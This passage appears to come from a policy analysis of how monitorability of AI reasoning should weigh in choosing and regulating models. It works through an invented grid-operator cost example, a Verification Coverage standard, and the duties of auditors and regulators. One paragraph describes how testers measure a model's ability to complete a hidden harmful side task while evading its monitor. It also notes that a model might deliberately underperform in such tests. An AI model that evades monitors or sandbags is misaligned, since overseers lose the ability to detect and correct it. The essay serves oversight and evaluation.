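A floor avoids the need to assign a value to such harms. It also prevents a vendor from making up for poor monitorability with better performance, which fits O'Keefe and Winter's principle that capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says it is unclear what level is sufficient for safety in a given field. It also warns that a firm commitment to reasoning text in its current form could hinder better safety methods. Since OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through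 their reasoning text, a fixed floor could exclude more of the best models each year.

A minimum catch rate can also rule out the safer model. With a minimum of 50%, a buyer would accept a model that makes 100 errors, 40 of them uncaught, and reject one that makes 10 errors, 6 of them uncaught.

A conditional floor limits this damage to the uses where internal evidence matters most. Konrad and colleagues themselves accept that such evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. But an organisation could avoid the floor by claiming that a person checks every output when she only clicks "approve". The organisation should therefore have to test her by adding known errors to her queue and counting how many she stops in time.

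### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose their own standard, Verification Coverage, for deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system for a particular purpose. It has six components:

| Component | Question | Suggested evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? | Share of logged queries within the declared scope |
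| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and data on how accurate checkers remain as models improve |
| Monitoring maturity | Does anyone detect failures and changes after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named party responsible? | The party's name in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | An appeal procedure, with response times and outcomes |
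| Revocation readiness | Can someone restrict or withdraw the system? | Set thresholds, a named decision-maker and the time needed to act |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores,

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆),

so a zero on any required component blocks the deployment until the organisation fixes the problem and repeats the evaluation. Six ones allow the responsible institution to consider the deployment but do not oblige it to approve.

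Konrad and colleagues also allow a weighted sum, but only alongside the six separate scores. With equal weights, a system that nobody is responsible for and a system with no appeal procedure would both score 5/6 (0.83), although they need different fixes.

Internal monitorability could serve as evidence of monitoring maturity. A measured catch rate would show how well a monitoring plan works, since a statistically sound plan can still miss most failures. The organisation could also make a minimum catch rate one of its thresholds for withdrawing the system. Under the lowest-score rule, even an excellent probe could not make up for the lack of a responsible person.

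Internal monitorability would matter more for uses where nobody can check the outputs in time. The monitor may then be the only check on each output, so the score for verifier strength depends on how much the monitor catches. If it catches too little, that component scores 0, which blocks the deployment under Konrad and colleagues' rule. The rule is therefore in effect a conditional floor, and a separate monitorability requirement is unnecessary for deciding whether a deployment may go ahead.

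The component scores may not be enough to choose a model, because three competing models could all score 1 on every component and the buyer would still not know which one lets the fewest errors through.

Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough for a 1. Konrad and colleagues instead rate existing rules as high, medium or low. For autonomous systems and critical infrastructure, they rate monitoring high, contestability low and the other four components medium. A grid operator that relied only on the existing rules would fail on five components if medium counted as 0. If medium counted as 1, it would still fail on contestability, unless it set up its own appeal procedure or the regulator did not require that component.

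### A grid operator compares three models

All the figures in this example are invented. A grid operator wants an AI agent to send 10,000 commands a year to its equipment, for example to open a switch. Most commands have to go out within seconds, so engineers can hold back only 5% for review. The operator tests three models on 10,000 simulated commands for which it knows the right answers:

- a closed frontier model, whose vendor runs probes and returns their scores;
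- an open-weight model, which the operator runs and probes itself;
- a smaller closed model, whose vendor supplies the full reasoning text.

An error that nobody catches costs $20,000 on average. Reviewing a command costs $40, or $60 for the smaller model because engineers also read its reasoning. The smaller model costs more to run than the frontier model because it writes much more text.

| | Frontier model | Open-weight model | Smaller model |
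| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 10,000 commands | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Errors caught at a 5% flag rate | 10 (25%) | 42 (60%) | 60 (75%) |
| Errors missed | 30 | 28 | 20 |
| Harm from missed errors | $600,000 | $560,000 | $400,000 |
| Review of 500 commands | $20,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Running the model | $80,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Total per year | $700,000 | $800,000 | $550,000 |

The operator should choose the flag rate before the test because the ranking of models can depend on it. In Carmichael's tests, Mistral 7B was slightly ahead of GPT-2 at a 5% flag rate, but at 30% the probe alone caught 12.6% of Mistral's errors and 16.5% of GPT-2's. The best rate also depends on what happens to a flagged command. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily try again. If the agent can propose another command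 within a second, the operator could flag far more than 5% of commands and involve engineers only when the monitor flags the second attempt too.

Disclosure gives the operator these figures but no rule for choosing a model. If the operator chooses by error rate, it will buy the frontier model. It will also buy the frontier model if monitorability is only a tie-breaker, because 40 errors and 70 errors are too far apart to count as a tie.

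If the criterion is a weight, the ranking depends on how the measures are scored. Suppose accuracy counts for 80% and the catch rate for 20%. If the operator uses the raw percentages, accuracy ranges only from 99.2% to 99.6%, so the catch rate decides the ranking. The smaller model comes first with 94 points and the frontier model last with 85. If the operator instead gives the best model on each measure 100 points and the worst 0, the frontier model comes first with 80 and the smaller model last with 20.

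Total cost avoids this problem, and here it favours the smaller model. The smaller model makes twice as many errors as the frontier model, but under the break-even rule for error rates it could make up to three times as many before it let more through. It costs $50,000 more to run and review but lets ten fewer errors through, so it is better if a missed error costs more than $5,000. The open-weight model comes last mainly because a single operator pays for all the hardware and staff. If ten operators shared that expense equally, its total would fall to $602,000, below the frontier model's.

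With a floor of 50%, the operator rejects the frontier model. If it then picks the more accurate of the other two, the open-weight model, it lets through eight more errors than it would with the smaller model. A conditional floor gives the same result here, because nobody can check most of the commands in time. With either floor, the operator would do better to choose the passing model with the lowest total cost.

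The example assumes a much larger gap in catch rates than Carmichael found for ordinary errors. At a 5% flag rate, the share of errors that only his probe caught differed by at most 3.5 percentage points between models. If the smaller model's catch rate were only 3.5 points above the frontier model's, the smaller model would let 57 errors through and the frontier model 30, so the operator should buy the frontier model.

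### Allowing for uncertainty in the catch rate

The catch rates in the example come from only 40 to 80 errors each, so chance could have changed them considerably. If a monitor catches a share p of n errors, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true catch rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| | Measured catch rate | 95% range | Total cost at the lower end |
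| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | 25% | 14% to 40% | $786,000 |
| Open-weight model | 60% | 48% to 71% | $964,000 |
| Smaller model | 75% | 65% to 83% | $718,000 |

The operator should compare the floor with the lower end of the range. Otherwise a model could pass by luck, and a vendor could repeat a small test until it got a good result. By this standard, the open-weight model no longer passes the 50% floor, leaving only the smaller model. The open-weight model might pass after a longer test. If its measured rate stayed at 60%, about 96 errors would be enough to pass, which would take roughly 13,700 simulated commands.

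The smaller model also has the lowest total cost when the operator uses the lower end of the catch-rate range for all three, but its lead over the frontier model shrinks from $150,000 to about $70,000. This does not prove that the smaller model is better, because the frontier model's true catch rate could be near the top of its range while the smaller model's is near the bottom. Comparing the errors that got through is more informative. The frontier model let through 30 and the smaller model 20, a difference of about 1.4 times its standard error. That leaves roughly an 8% chance that the frontier model's true rate of missed errors is no higher than the smaller model's. In a test of about 20,000 commands, a gap of the same proportion would meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

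Using the lower end can be unfair to very accurate models. If a model makes only five errors in the test and the monitor catches four, the range is 38% to 96%. The model fails because the lower end is below the floor, although only one error got through. The operator could add harder commands to produce more errors, though the catch rate may differ from that in ordinary use. Alternatively, it could limit the errors that get through instead of setting a floor for the catch rate.

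A narrow range doesn't guarantee a good measurement either. When Carmichael trained probes on too little text, they gave nearly the same low score every time, so the result looked precise but was misleading. The operator should check whether training the probe on more data raises the catch rate.

### The same models on a task with checks

Suppose the operator also wants a model to draft 10,000 plans a year for switching off equipment during maintenance. There are days to spare, so every plan goes through a computer simulation of the grid and then to an engineer. Together they catch 98% of errors, and correcting each one costs $500. The checks cost the same for every model, so the comparison leaves them out. If the models make as many errors as before, the costs are:

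| | Frontier model | Open-weight model | Smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 10,000 plans | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| Errors that pass the checks | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Harm from these errors | $16,000 | $28,000 | $32,000 |
| Correcting the other errors | $19,600 | $34,300 | $39,200 |
| Running the model | $80,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Total per year | $115,600 | $282,300 | $191,200 |

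The frontier model now has the lowest total cost, and the smaller model falls to second. The operator doesn't need an internal monitor for this task. Even if the monitor caught 75% of the smaller model's remaining errors, it would prevent only 1.2 errors a year, which would save $24,000 but require $30,000 of extra review.

If the monitors' catch rates are also the same as before, the five forms lead to these choices:

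| Form | Commands, measured catch rate | Commands, lower end of range | Checked plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure, then lowest error rate | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
| Tie-breaker | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
| Weight, as total cost | Smaller | Smaller | Frontier |
| Floor of 50%, then lowest error rate | Open-weight | Smaller | Open-weight, or smaller at the lower end |
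| Conditional floor, then lowest error rate | Open-weight | Smaller | Frontier |

If the operator set a floor for every use, it would reject the best model for drafting plans. Buying the open-weight model instead would cost about $167,000 more a year and let through nearly twice as many errors. The operator would choose different models for the two tasks only if it used total cost or the conditional floor.

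### Which form suits deployers, auditors and regulators

A deployer knows what its errors cost and how many cases its staff can review, so it is best placed to use a weight based on total cost. It should add a floor for uses where nobody can check the outputs in time. A deployer too small to run its own tests can justify little more than a tie-breaker based on an auditor's results. Deployers can enforce any of these by refusing to buy a model or by limiting what it may do.

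Konrad and colleagues would make a named "deployer of record" responsible for verifying the system in each use. When a company builds an open-weight model into a product for a sensitive use, that responsibility would pass to the company. If a software firm sold the grid operator a control system based on such a model, the firm would have to test it for that purpose, whatever the model's developer had published.

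Auditors can measure things in a closed model that deployers can't, but they don't know how much harm an error would do to each deployer. So they should verify vendors' disclosures and leave the choice of model to deployers. A useful audit would report the number of errors tested, the catch rate with its range, the flag rate, the monitor used and the auditor's level of access. If two auditors disagree, they should publish both results, as Konrad and colleagues recommend, instead of averaging them. Davies and Bearman compared developers, and want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat the comparison with deeper access.

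Auditors can also test how well a model can deliberately evade monitoring. Redwood Research suggests giving the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measuring how often it completes the side task without the monitor noticing. Testers start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, move on to an optimised prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. Customers of a closed model can usually try only the prompts. Without the fine-tuning, a model that deliberately underperforms in the test could appear easier to monitor than it is. An auditor can refuse to confirm the vendor's figures, though she cannot ban the model.

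Unlike a single buyer, a regulator can make every vendor disclose its results, but it also has to be able to check them. Constantin reports that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples show what kind of test the developer ran, but five are far too few to estimate a catch rate. Even if all five were errors that the monitor had caught, the true rate could be as low as about 55%. Officials also couldn't rerun a monitor that reads reasoning text unless the samples included that text. Delaney and colleagues therefore have good reason to want governments to develop ways to verify compliance before they need them.

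Regulators should not set a numerical floor for internal monitorability until there is an agreed test. They could instead write a conditional floor as a duty on deployers. For example, before letting an agent control grid equipment without approval for each command, an operator would have to show that its safeguards stop an agreed share of errors before they do harm. Those safeguards could be limits on the agent's permissions, automatic checks of each command, an internal monitor or a combination. If the operator could not show this, the regulator could forbid that use and still let the operator use the same model to draft maintenance plans.
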